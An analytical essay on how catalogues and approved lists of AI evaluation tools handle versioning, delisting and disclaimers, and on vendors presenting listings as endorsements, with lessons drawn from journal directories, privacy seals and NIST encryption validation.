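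Delisting is appropriate when nobody can or will repair a tool. When the OECD removes an entry under its two-year rule, users can't tell whether the tool was neglected or misleading. It is better to keep a page for each delisted tool with the date, the reason and the uses that remain acceptable, because old reports will still cite its scores.

Choosing a replacement should be a separate decision from withdrawing a tool. OpenAI withdrew its support for one benchmark and recommended another in the same announcement, then had to retract the recommendation after auditing the second as thoroughly as the first. In July it named no direct successor and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. These will need auditing too. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose makers wrote and reviewed its instructions themselves, and classed 29 of its 113 tasks as underspecified.

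### Pinned versions and corrected ones

The Inspect Evals register requires pinned versions, which keep scores comparable but preserve known errors. Scores from a corrected version are no longer comparable with the old ones.

Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has 400 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 40 of them. A developer takes extra precautions with any model that scores 75% or more. In January model A gets credit for 280 of the 360 sound questions and for 8 of the faulty ones, where it happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. It scores 72%, so the developer releases it without the precautions. In June the test's maker corrects the key, and model B scores 80% on the new version, which makes it look eight points more capable than model A.

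If the evaluator kept model A's answers, it can mark them again with the corrected key without rerunning the model. Suppose 30 of the 40 answers turn out to be right. Model A's score rises to 77.5%, which leaves a gap of 2.5 points that could easily be chance. The new score also puts model A above the developer's limit, so the January decision was wrong and the developer should hear about it at once.

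An evaluator can re-score saved answers if only the answer key or the scorer has changed. On coding benchmarks, for example, it can run corrected tests on saved code fixes. If the benchmark's maker has reworded the questions, the evaluator has to run the model again, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn it. In that case, the evaluator can still compare the withdrawn model with another on the questions that both versions of the benchmark share, if it has a result for each question. If it has only the withdrawn model's total score, it should not compare the two.

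A tool's maker can use version numbers to show users when an update has changed its scores. Epoch AI changed its edition of SWE-bench Verified to 2.0.0 when an upgrade altered the scores, and to 2.0.1, 2.0.2 and 2.0.3 for changes that it didn't expect to affect them. After the large upgrade, it re-ran key models and set its main graph to show only results from 2.0.0 onwards. A small change that seems harmless can still affect scores, so a maker should re-run one or two models to check. Epoch AI also plans to publish the code revision used for each run, which would let outsiders trace a shift in scores to a particular change.

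A listing body can keep both versions available, as Epoch has with FrontierMath, if it marks the old one "superseded, for reproducing earlier results only" and requires the corrected one for any new decision. Makers can save up minor corrections and release them together, so users don't face a new version every week. They shouldn't hold a correction for the next release if the error could move a model across a safety limit, and the listing body should publish a warning as soon as someone confirms such an error.

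## Whether a listing is taken for an endorsement

A listing body can publish disclaimers, but it can't control how other people describe its list. The OECD and the British government state beside their catalogues that they don't endorse the entries, yet some companies have announced their products' inclusion in terms that contradict those disclaimers.

### The OECD's two statements

The OECD writes on the main page of its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that its Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity". But at the foot of the same page, it writes that the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". It repeats this disclaimer on the form for proposing a new metric, just below a promise to review each submission.

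Both statements can be true, because the Secretariat reviews the descriptions and not the tools. But a reader who sees only the first could reasonably assume that someone at the OECD had tried the tool.

Other wording on the page makes this mistake easier. The OECD says it is hard to know which tools are the most effective, then presents its catalogue as the place to find and share tools. A hurried reader might think the catalogue picks out the effective ones, which the OECD doesn't claim. The phrase "for Trustworthy AI" in the title describes what the tools are meant to achieve, but readers could easily take it as a judgement of the tools.

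Mistaking a listing for an endorsement can greatly inflate a reader's confidence in a tool. Suppose half the tools in a field are sound, and a list's entry check admits sound and weak tools at the same rate. A listed tool then has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as an unlisted one. A reader who believes that experts reviewed the tool, and that they accept 90% of sound tools and 12% of weak ones, would put the chance at 88%.

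### How vendors announce a listing

Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software and audits, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its tools, and introduced them with "The approved tools include". The OECD did accept the entries, so "accepted" is defensible, but "approved tools" contradicts the disclaimer. Two of the five products on the company's list are audits it carries out for clients, so the announcement used the OECD's name to promote an evaluator as well as its tools.

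In a later press release, Holistic AI (2024) used the more accurate word "included", but called the catalogue a one-stop shop for "robust solutions". The OECD doesn't claim to have checked whether the listed tools are robust.

Other companies treated a listing as a sign of merit. Lumenova AI (2023), which sells risk-management software, called its listing a "recognition" and a testament to its dedication to responsible AI. BABL AI, an auditing firm, at first said only that the OECD had added it to the database (Werner, 2024, *BABL AI Added to OECD.AI Database*). But in a February 2026 update to that announcement, it linked the value of being visible there to demand for "trusted, third-party AI assurance providers".

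None of these four announcements mentions the disclaimer, which shows that the problem isn't limited to one vendor. Because they aren't a representative sample, they can't show how often vendors leave it out.

### One product on two lists

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies of ways to check AI systems, most of them submitted by the organisations that use or sell the techniques. DSIT states in the introduction that including a case study "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation" and that the aim is to show the range of options. This notice is near the top of the page, where readers are more likely to see it than at the foot.

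Enzai, another governance software company, announced that the government had "featured" four of its products in the portfolio. That word is accurate, but Enzai repeated the department's sentence about who would find the portfolio useful and left out the notice that follows shortly after it.

People with nothing to sell passed the notice on. Computer Weekly reported it, and *AI assurance techniques*, Whittaker's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, says that the government did not endorse the 72 use cases then in the portfolio. A vendor's incentives may therefore matter more than where the notice appears, though a few examples can't establish that.

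The two catalogues also share entries. DSIT sends readers to the OECD's catalogue and has said that its own case studies will appear there. One of them, about how the company Advai tests computer vision for the security industry, is on the OECD site with a note that it was published jointly with the UK portfolio. When Holistic AI announced that the UK portfolio had accepted five of its products, it added that the OECD had accepted them earlier. A buyer could mistake a listing in both catalogues for endorsement by two public bodies.

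### What the World Privacy Forum counted

Mistaking a listing for an endorsement does more harm if the listed tool is faulty. In 2023, Kaye and Dixon surveyed more than 30 tools and related projects for the World Privacy Forum, mostly from governments and international bodies. Eighteen met their definition of an AI governance tool, which covers anything from a procurement form to software if it helps people map, measure or manage an AI system's risks. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME.

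Kaye and Dixon did not choose the 18 tools at random, and they left out corporate tools, so the percentage can't be extended to governance tools in general. Andrews writes in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that they both belong to the OECD's own network of AI experts and that Dixon helped create the catalogue.

The four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups, has weaknesses even in American hiring. One criticism Kaye and Dixon cite is that it ignores statistical uncertainty. If an employer hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold, although hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer that hires 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.83, although chance would almost never produce such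 a large gap.

The rule was also hard to spot, since only one of the 18 tools seemed to mention it by name. Others referred to software that relies on the rule's 80% threshold, such as the University of Chicago's Aequitas, IBM's AI Fairness 360, and BlackBoxAuditing.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides a model's output among the inputs the model used. It adapts a method that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing credit among the players in a cooperative game. To find an input's share, the analyst adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when that input is added.

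Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant 50 points. For one applicant, knowing her income alone raises the score to 70, knowing her postcode alone raises it to 60, and knowing both raises it to 75. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is 17.5. The postcode adds 10 or 5, so its share is 7.5. Together they account for the 25 points between her score and the average.

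The shares depend on what the analyst counts as a separate fact. If the data includes both monthly and annual income and the analyst counts them separately, each gets about 9.2 points and the postcode gets 6.7. Monthly income now looks only slightly more important than the postcode, although the applicant's score hasn't changed. Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values meant. Some trusted the tools because they were popular.

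LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also explains one decision at a time. It makes random variations on a single case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. A second run uses different variations, so it can give a different explanation of the same decision. The formula can also mislead if it is too simple to match the model's behaviour near that case. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate the explanations.

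Some researchers Kaye and Dixon cite find SHAP useful for understanding certain aspects of a model, but warn that it can require a lot of computation and can lead to wrong conclusions if misapplied. "Contested" is therefore a fairer description of SHAP than "faulty".

### Mentioning a measure and relying on it

Kaye and Dixon's appendix gives enough detail to separate the tools that use a contested measure from those that only refer to one.

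| Tool | Contested measure or software | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's standard bidding terms for AI projects | LIME | Possible way to explain decisions |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values | Described, with a detailed workbook section |
| India's approach document on responsible AI | SHAP, LIME | Mentioned under explainability |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's fairness methodology | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | Mentioned, with a warning in a related document that SHAP and LIME may introduce bias |
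| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | SHAP built into the software |
| US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | Example of guidance to consider |
| OECD catalogue | All three measures | 15 entries |

AI Verify is the only one of the seven that clearly runs a contested measure itself. The development bank's handbook explains how to use one, and the OECD lists tools that contain them. The other four only mention or suggest such measures. By this stricter count, one of the 18 tools builds in a contested measure, or two if the handbook is included.

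The American framework is an especially weak case of endorsement. It suggests considering AI Fairness 360, which contains several methods, and Kaye and Dixon object to one of them, the Disparate Impact Remover. An agency could follow the suggestion without ever using the 80% threshold.

Press reports left out these distinctions. VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools "include 'faulty fixes'", and Andrews wrote that more than a third had "critical flaws". Kaye had used similar language in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*. She said that 38% included "faulty AI fixes", and explained only later that the figure covered tools that mentioned or suggested the methods. She was more careful with Andrews, saying that the researchers knew too little about the Monetary Authority's tool to judge how much its reference to the four-fifths rule affected the results.

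Kaye and Dixon report "at least 12" problematic items in the OECD's catalogue in their findings but list 15 in the appendix, probably because 12 of the entries involve LIME or some use of Shapley values, such as SHAP, and the other three are the fairness packages. Two of the 12, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, estimate how much individual training examples contribute to a model, so criticism of SHAP as an explanation of decisions doesn't automatically apply to them. Kaye and Dixon don't say how many entries they searched, so the 15 can't be turned into an error rate for the catalogue.

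### The OECD's reply

Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns. She said it could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any. Her answer supports the disclaimer over the broader reading of "vets submissions". She also said the OECD was working on a way for people to report possible problems with a tool, and that it took feedback on options for testing SHAP and LIME by trying to break them.

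Kaye wanted more than a reporting system. She told Hendrix that influential organisations in particular needed to evaluate tools better before publishing them, because governments around the world look to the OECD for guidance. The capacity problem Perset raised is a serious obstacle to that. But the OECD could act on the 2023 findings without vetting everything, by adding to each of the 15 entries a sentence that describes the criticism and links to the research.

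As of July 2026, the catalogue's main page still did not describe how to report a faulty tool. The OECD may offer a way to do so on individual entries.

Kaye and Dixon's organisation, the World Privacy Forum, has since studied how governments use such tools. Its *AI Governance Tools* page links to case studies of Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, whose designers have revised its criteria and scoring, and of a Chilean agency that had to weigh vendors' prices against criteria such as discrimination. The organisation has also urged the US government to support repeatable testing of governance tools. The page has no newer count to compare with the one from 2023, so it doesn't show whether the contested measures have become more or less common.

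### How shared lists spread errors

BlackBoxAuditing and the Disparate Impact Remover in AI Fairness 360 both draw on the same 2015 research, which based a measure of disparate impact on the four-fifths rule, an 80% threshold. Two Singaporean bodies and the US Government Accountability Office then referred to AI Fairness 360 in their own guidance, and the OECD listed both packages. A cautious user might be reassured if the two packages agreed, but their agreement would be little evidence that the threshold suited the case.

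Abbas and colleagues identified the same danger in their own library, Inspect Evals. They warned that a central collection could become a single point of failure, and that errors in its code could spread through the research community as more people adopted it.

Suppose 50 organisations need a certain benchmark, and each writes its own copy with a 10% chance of a serious error. On average, five will get wrong results. If they all use one copy from a shared library instead, and that copy also has a 10% chance of a serious error, the average is still five, but either all 50 get wrong results or none do. The shared error is also harder to notice, because all 50 organisations would get the same scores. With separate copies, the five would get different scores from the other 45 and might ask why.

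Sharing still has a large advantage if it allows a better review. If the reviewers reduce the chance of an error to 2%, the average number of organisations with wrong results falls from five to one, and a single correction can reach everyone. But there is a 2% chance that all 50 are wrong. For a decision such as whether to release a dangerous model, it would be worth having someone write a second version from the original paper without looking at the shared code.

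Users who mistake a listing for an endorsement have less reason to check the tool themselves, because they think an expert already has. If they knew that nobody had tested it, they might at least run a few cases by hand.

### Whether disclaimers change what readers do

The vendors' announcements are only indirect evidence of what buyers believe. Neither the OECD nor DSIT reports alongside its notice how many visitors read it or whether it affects their choices.

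A course page by AI Singapore, a national AI programme, gives a small sign of how readers might understand the OECD's catalogue. It describes a catalogue of this kind as a possible source of "guidelines and standards for AI developers to follow", then directs students to the OECD's. The description is partly right, since the OECD does list guidelines and standards, but a student could conclude that a tool becomes a standard by being listed.

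A disclaimer can also be useful to its publisher even if no visitor reads it. In the second sentence of its notice, the OECD denies responsibility for problems that result from posting links to other people's tools, and that denial may help it in a legal dispute.

A notice inside the entry is probably more effective than one at the foot of the page, because people who copy the description will usually copy the notice with it. In November 2026 the OECD listed a security questionnaire called the Unofficial OWASP Agentic Top 10 Checklist. OWASP is a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, and a separate company made the checklist. The entry's description ends by stating that OWASP has not endorsed the tool. The OECD could add an equally plain sentence about its own role to every entry, which would be especially helpful because official and unofficial tools appear side by side.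 In August the OECD had added GovAI, the Australian government's official AI platform, to the same catalogue.

The OECD could test the effect by randomly showing visitors one of three versions of an entry: one without a notice, one with the notice at the foot of the page, and one with "The OECD has not tested this tool" next to the name. It could then ask visitors whether the OECD had tested the tool. With 400 visitors per version, a drop in wrong answers from 40% to 30% between two versions would be too large to attribute to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 percentage points.

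Visitors might give the right answer and still prefer a tool because of the OECD's name. The experiment should therefore also ask them to choose between a weaker tool that is in the catalogue and a better one that isn't. If the notice corrected visitors' answers but not their choices, clearer wording alone would not solve the problem.

Vendors need a separate rule for announcing that they are listed, since buyers may see only the announcement. The OECD and DSIT could require companies, as a condition of listing, to use a standard sentence such as "Listed in the OECD catalogue, which does not test or endorse tools". An official could find many breaches by searching the web for the catalogue's name, and could remove the entry of any company that refused to correct its announcement. Some companies would probably lose interest in being listed, and they may be the ones that cared more about using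 the OECD's name than about sharing a tool.

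## What approved lists in other fields got right and wrong

Nobody appears to have measured how many weak tools get onto lists of AI evaluation tools, or how many sound ones the lists leave out. Researchers have measured such errors on lists of scientific journals and of websites, and the American and Canadian governments have approved encryption products for about 30 years.

### A fake paper and two lists of journals

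In 2012 the best-known approved list of open-access journals, which are free to read, was the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ). Its staff reviewed each journal before listing it, but relied on information from the publisher. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian in Colorado, kept a well-known blacklist of publishers he considered "predatory" for faults ranging from hidden charges to poor English. About one in five of the publishers on Beall's list also had a journal in the DOAJ.

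The journalist John Bohannon tested both lists and published the results in *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (Science, 2013). He wrote a paper claiming that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. Only the treated cells had received alcohol, which kills cells, so the experiment could not show that the chemical did anything. Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard helped him make the errors obvious to any competent reviewer.

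Bohannon sent versions of the paper, under invented names, to one journal from each of 304 publishers. Of these publishers, 167 were in the DOAJ, 121 were on Beall's list and 16 were on both. By the time he published, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The other 49 were still considering it or seemed to be abandoned. Among publishers that reached a decision, 45% of those in the DOAJ and 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

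The gap between 45% and 82% suggests that the lists separated better publishers from worse ones. But the 45% figure is not the share of weak journals in the DOAJ, because Bohannon considered only English-language journals that charged authors a standard fee (2,054 of the 8,250 listed) and counted each publisher once, however many journals it had.

The blacklist made mistakes too. A 2013 article in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, argues that Beall falsely accused nearly one in five of the publishers on his list, because 18% of them did not accept the paper. But one correct rejection is weak evidence that a publisher is sound, so the share falsely accused could be lower.

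A listing body could test benchmarks for AI agents in a similar way. It could run the do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues used on τ-bench against every agent benchmark it lists, and publish the scores. There are fewer benchmarks than journals, and a program can do most of the testing. But the results would go out of date sooner, because a benchmark's code can change overnight, and the test would miss wrong answer keys.

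### What the DOAJ's clean-up removed

The DOAJ's reform began before Bohannon's test. Its parent company announced stricter criteria in December 2012, a month before the first fake papers went out. Frantsvåg (2019), in *The DOAJ Spring Cleaning 2016 and What Was Removed*, thinks the test made the reform more urgent. From March 2014 the DOAJ required more information from journals, and every journal already listed had to reapply.

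On 9 May 2016 the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) removed the journals that had not reapplied. DOAJ (2016) put the number at about 3,300. Frantsvåg compared the list before and after and counted 2,859, or 24.6% of the total. No review had found these journals weak. According to infoDOCKET, the DOAJ said it had emailed each journal's contact at least four times, but it told Frantsvåg that it had probably failed to reach some small publishers because their contact details were out of date. Single-journal publishers as a group lost nearly a third of their titles, while publishers with more than 50 journals lost hardly any.

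The completed reviews allow a rough estimate of how many sound journals the DOAJ lost. It evaluated 6,359 reapplications and rejected 2,058, about a third. Suppose that 15% of the removed journals had already closed, the usual share among removals, and that the rest would have passed at the same rate as those that reapplied. The DOAJ would then have wrongly excluded about 1,640 journals. The real number may well be lower, because a journal that expected to fail had less reason to reapply. If only a third of the working journals would have passed, the number would be about 810. Frantsvåg, who sits on the DOAJ's advisory board, concludes that most of the working journals deserved to be listed.

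None of this shows how many weak journals remained on the list. Finding that out would take a second test like Bohannon's. The DOAJ also introduced a seal for journals that met extra criteria, but these covered openness and how easily readers could find the articles. The seal explicitly had no bearing on the quality of the papers (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2014).

Some people took the removals as a judgement of quality. One website reported that the DOAJ had excluded 3,000 "dubious" journals. Wrong exclusions also did more harm as funders began to rely on the list. Norwegian funds normally refunded authors' fees only for listed journals, and Plan S, an initiative by research funders, made a DOAJ listing one of its conditions.

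The same could happen to AI evaluation tools if a government accepted only tests from an approved list. A sound benchmark could be dropped from the list because the student who wrote it had graduated and no longer checked the email address on file. But if the benchmark is public, the listing body could mark the entry "maker not reached" and review it without the maker's help instead of removing it.

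### How the mix of applicants changes a list

The makers of weak products often have the most to gain from a seal of approval, because buyers would otherwise avoid their products. If this leads them to apply more often than the makers of sound products, *adverse selection* makes the list worse even when reviewers work as carefully as before.

The following figures are invented. A listing body receives 100 applications, and its reviewers reject 80% of weak tools and 10% of sound ones.

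| | 30 of 100 applicants are weak | 60 of 100 applicants are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tools listed | 6 | 12 |
| Sound tools listed | 63 | 36 |
| All tools listed | 69 | 48 |
| Share of listed tools that are weak | 8.7% | 25% |

The reviewers are equally accurate in both columns, but a user of the second list is almost three times as likely to pick a weak tool. The reviewers would have to reject about 94% of weak tools, instead of 80%, to bring the share of weak tools on the second list down to the first list's 8.7%.

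A list can even be worse than no list. Suppose only 20% of the tools nobody submitted are weak. Although the reviewers of the second list removed most of the weak applicants, a listed tool is still more likely to be weak than one that was never submitted. A listing body can reduce this problem by seeking out tools itself, as Inspect Evals' maintainers did, instead of waiting for applications.

### Websites with the TRUSTe seal

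TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked whether sites with the seal behaved better than sites without it. He measured behaviour using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs each site offered, installed them on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared these ratings with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million popular sites, and did the same for a rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau.

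| Seal | Popular sites with the seal | Rated untrustworthy | Share | Share among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Edelman shows with Bayes' rule that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

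By his counts, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal. An untrustworthy site was therefore more than twice as likely to have it, and a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with forms and downloads. Such sites have more reason to buy a privacy seal and more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, which could have innocently explained the original gap. The difference was statistically significant, though the estimated effect was about half as large as in his simplest comparison.

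TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that some of the members Edelman had criticised by name had left the programme, and that another was on its customer list by mistake. The first objection limits what the study can show, because TRUSTe's rules for the seal did not restrict how many emails a site could send or whether its downloads contained spyware. A site could therefore follow those rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But many visitors probably took the seal as a sign that a site was safe, and the study is good evidence that they were wrong to do so.

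TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own accounts of their practices. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none had led it to require a member to change anything. In its terms and conditions, it told the public not to rely on its certifications.

BBBOnLine charged almost as much, up to $7,000, so the fee alone can't explain why its members did better. It required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and examined applicants in more detail. However, only three of 287 sites were untrustworthy, so the true share of untrustworthy sites could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, which includes the 2.5% for sites without the seal. The stricter review was slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

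Edelman also found that TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. Its first 28 members, in January 1998, included no untrustworthy sites, but 28 is too few to prove much. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He had to judge past members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main result. He suggests that trustworthy early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then use until the public noticed. A list of AI tools that starts with a few famous benchmarks could make later entries seem more credible in the same way.

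TRUSTe's later checks were also poor. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 the company skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out reviews in most cases. If a listing body showed the date of the last review beside each entry, users could see when it had missed one.

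The comparison with AI tools fits commercial products best, such as governance software, whose sellers already advertise their listings. A university group that publishes a free benchmark has less to gain from a seal. Adverse selection is therefore probably weaker among research benchmarks, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Edelman's method would be hard to repeat on a list of AI tools. On a list of 120 tools, a gap as large as the one he found would mean about six bad tools instead of the usual three, and chance alone would produce six or more about one time in 12. Edelman could also see within weeks whether a site sent spam. An auditor can find a wrong answer key almost as quickly, but it may take years to learn whether a test of dangerous capabilities predicts real harm. Owners can change both websites and benchmarks the day after approval. A listing body can guard against this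 by approving only a specific version of a benchmark, but it can't prevent a company from changing its conduct.

### How governments validate encryption

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software inside a product that encrypts data. NIST and a Canadian agency have jointly validated such modules since 1995. The maker hires an independent laboratory, accredited for this work, to test the module against a published standard, and government reviewers check the findings before listing the module. The programme thus approves both the evaluators and the products. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, US federal agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, so they have a strong incentive to use the list.

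In 2002 the programme's director reported that laboratories had found security flaws in about half of the modules submitted and documentation errors in almost all of them, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). LinuxSecurity's *FIPS Testing Finds Lots Of Mistakes In Crypto IT* puts the number with security flaws at 80 of 164. By 2011 the share was 61%, and makers had corrected the flaws during testing, according to NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. NIST concluded that without the programme, the federal government would have had a less than even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography.

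That conclusion assumes that makers would have sold the same flawed modules without laboratory testing. Some may have checked their modules less carefully because they knew a laboratory would test them. The figures also include only the flaws that the laboratories found, not those they missed.

Still, correcting faults has an advantage over rejecting products. In the invented example with 60 weak applicants, the reviewers catch 48 of the weak tools. If the makers repair all 48, and the makers of the four sound tools rejected by mistake clear up the misunderstanding, all 100 tools end up on the list. The share of weak tools on it falls from 25% to 12%, and no sound tools are left out. This depends on makers having a reason to do the work. A company that wants to sell to the government has one, but a researcher who has already published a benchmark may not.

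Validation has also been slow. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in recent years testing and validation could take up to two years, while makers released new software every few weeks or months. It attributes the delays to staff shortages, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. The programme has validated just over 5,000 modules in about 31 years, or roughly 160 a year. Many AI benchmarks would be saturated within two years.

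NIST's remedy is to automate part of the work. Under the new system, the laboratory describes the module and receives a list of the evidence it must supply. Software then checks each submission for gaps before a government reviewer sees it. Celi and colleagues still expect to need a person to catch errors such as a network switch submitted as software. A listing body for benchmarks could automate the same kind of check, but it would not catch a bad test that was fully documented.

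### Updates to a validated module

A certificate covers one version of a module in the environment where the laboratory tested it. If the maker fixes a security hole, the new version is not validated. An agency then has to choose between a validated module with a known hole and a repaired one without a certificate.

NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026) strongly recommends installing the patch but leaves the decision to each agency. The maker of the cryptographic module should then have a laboratory test the new version promptly, and NIST has a faster process for patches that fix publicly reported vulnerabilities. atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) explains that, under an older version of the standard, NIST waived its fee for these patches and required the laboratory to repeat only the relevant tests. A module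 needed a full new validation if its maker changed more than 30% of the security-relevant parts.

A listing body for benchmarks could copy the quick route for corrections, but should be careful about setting a threshold by the size of the change, which is a poor guide to its effect on results. For example, changing one line of a scorer can affect every result.

Validation also expires. A module normally stays on the active list for five years and then moves to a historical list, where agencies may keep using it in existing systems but may not put it in new ones. If NIST revokes a validation, agencies must stop using the module. Because expired and revoked modules are listed separately, users can tell a module that is merely old from one that is unsafe, which they couldn't do if both were simply removed. Five years is too long for most benchmarks, though.

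### Strong encryption behind a weak password program

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS reported that it could read the files on several validated USB drives within seconds without knowing the password. The makers, SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston, confirmed the problem, according to IEEE Spectrum. SySS did not break the drives' strong encryption. *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an account that places the flaw in the Windows program that checked the password. When a user entered the right password, the program sent the drive a string of characters that was the same for every password and every drive of that type. An attacker who knew the string could unlock such a drive by sending it, without the password.

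NIST said its initial analysis pointed to the password program that authorised decryption, not the module it had certified, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010). If that analysis was right, the drives were unsafe even though the certificate was accurate. Buyers who saw "FIPS certified" on the packaging could not easily tell that the validation did not cover the password program. NIST was still considering whether to change its process.

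Products certified under another scheme, Common Criteria, have also had serious flaws. Accredited laboratories evaluate these products, and more than 30 countries recognise the certificates. *SoK* (2026), which draws on experience in one such laboratory, lists critical vulnerabilities that researchers found in products certified at high levels of assurance, and describes a gap between products that conform on paper and products that are secure in use. After someone finds a flaw, it can be hard to work out which certified products have it, because much of the certification data is in unstructured documents. *sec-certs* (2023) presents software that collects the certificates and automatically matches them with a public vulnerability database. A listing body for AI tools could avoid most of this work by recording the exact version of each benchmark and its software dependencies in a machine-readable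 form.

The USB drives closely resemble a sound benchmark run on faulty testing software. An entry should therefore name the testing software and settings the reviewers used, and state that the approval does not cover others.

Encryption is much easier to judge than AI safety, however. A laboratory can test an encryption algorithm on inputs with known correct outputs, and a successful attack like the one by SySS leaves little doubt that a product is weak. It is seldom so obvious when a benchmark measures the wrong ability.
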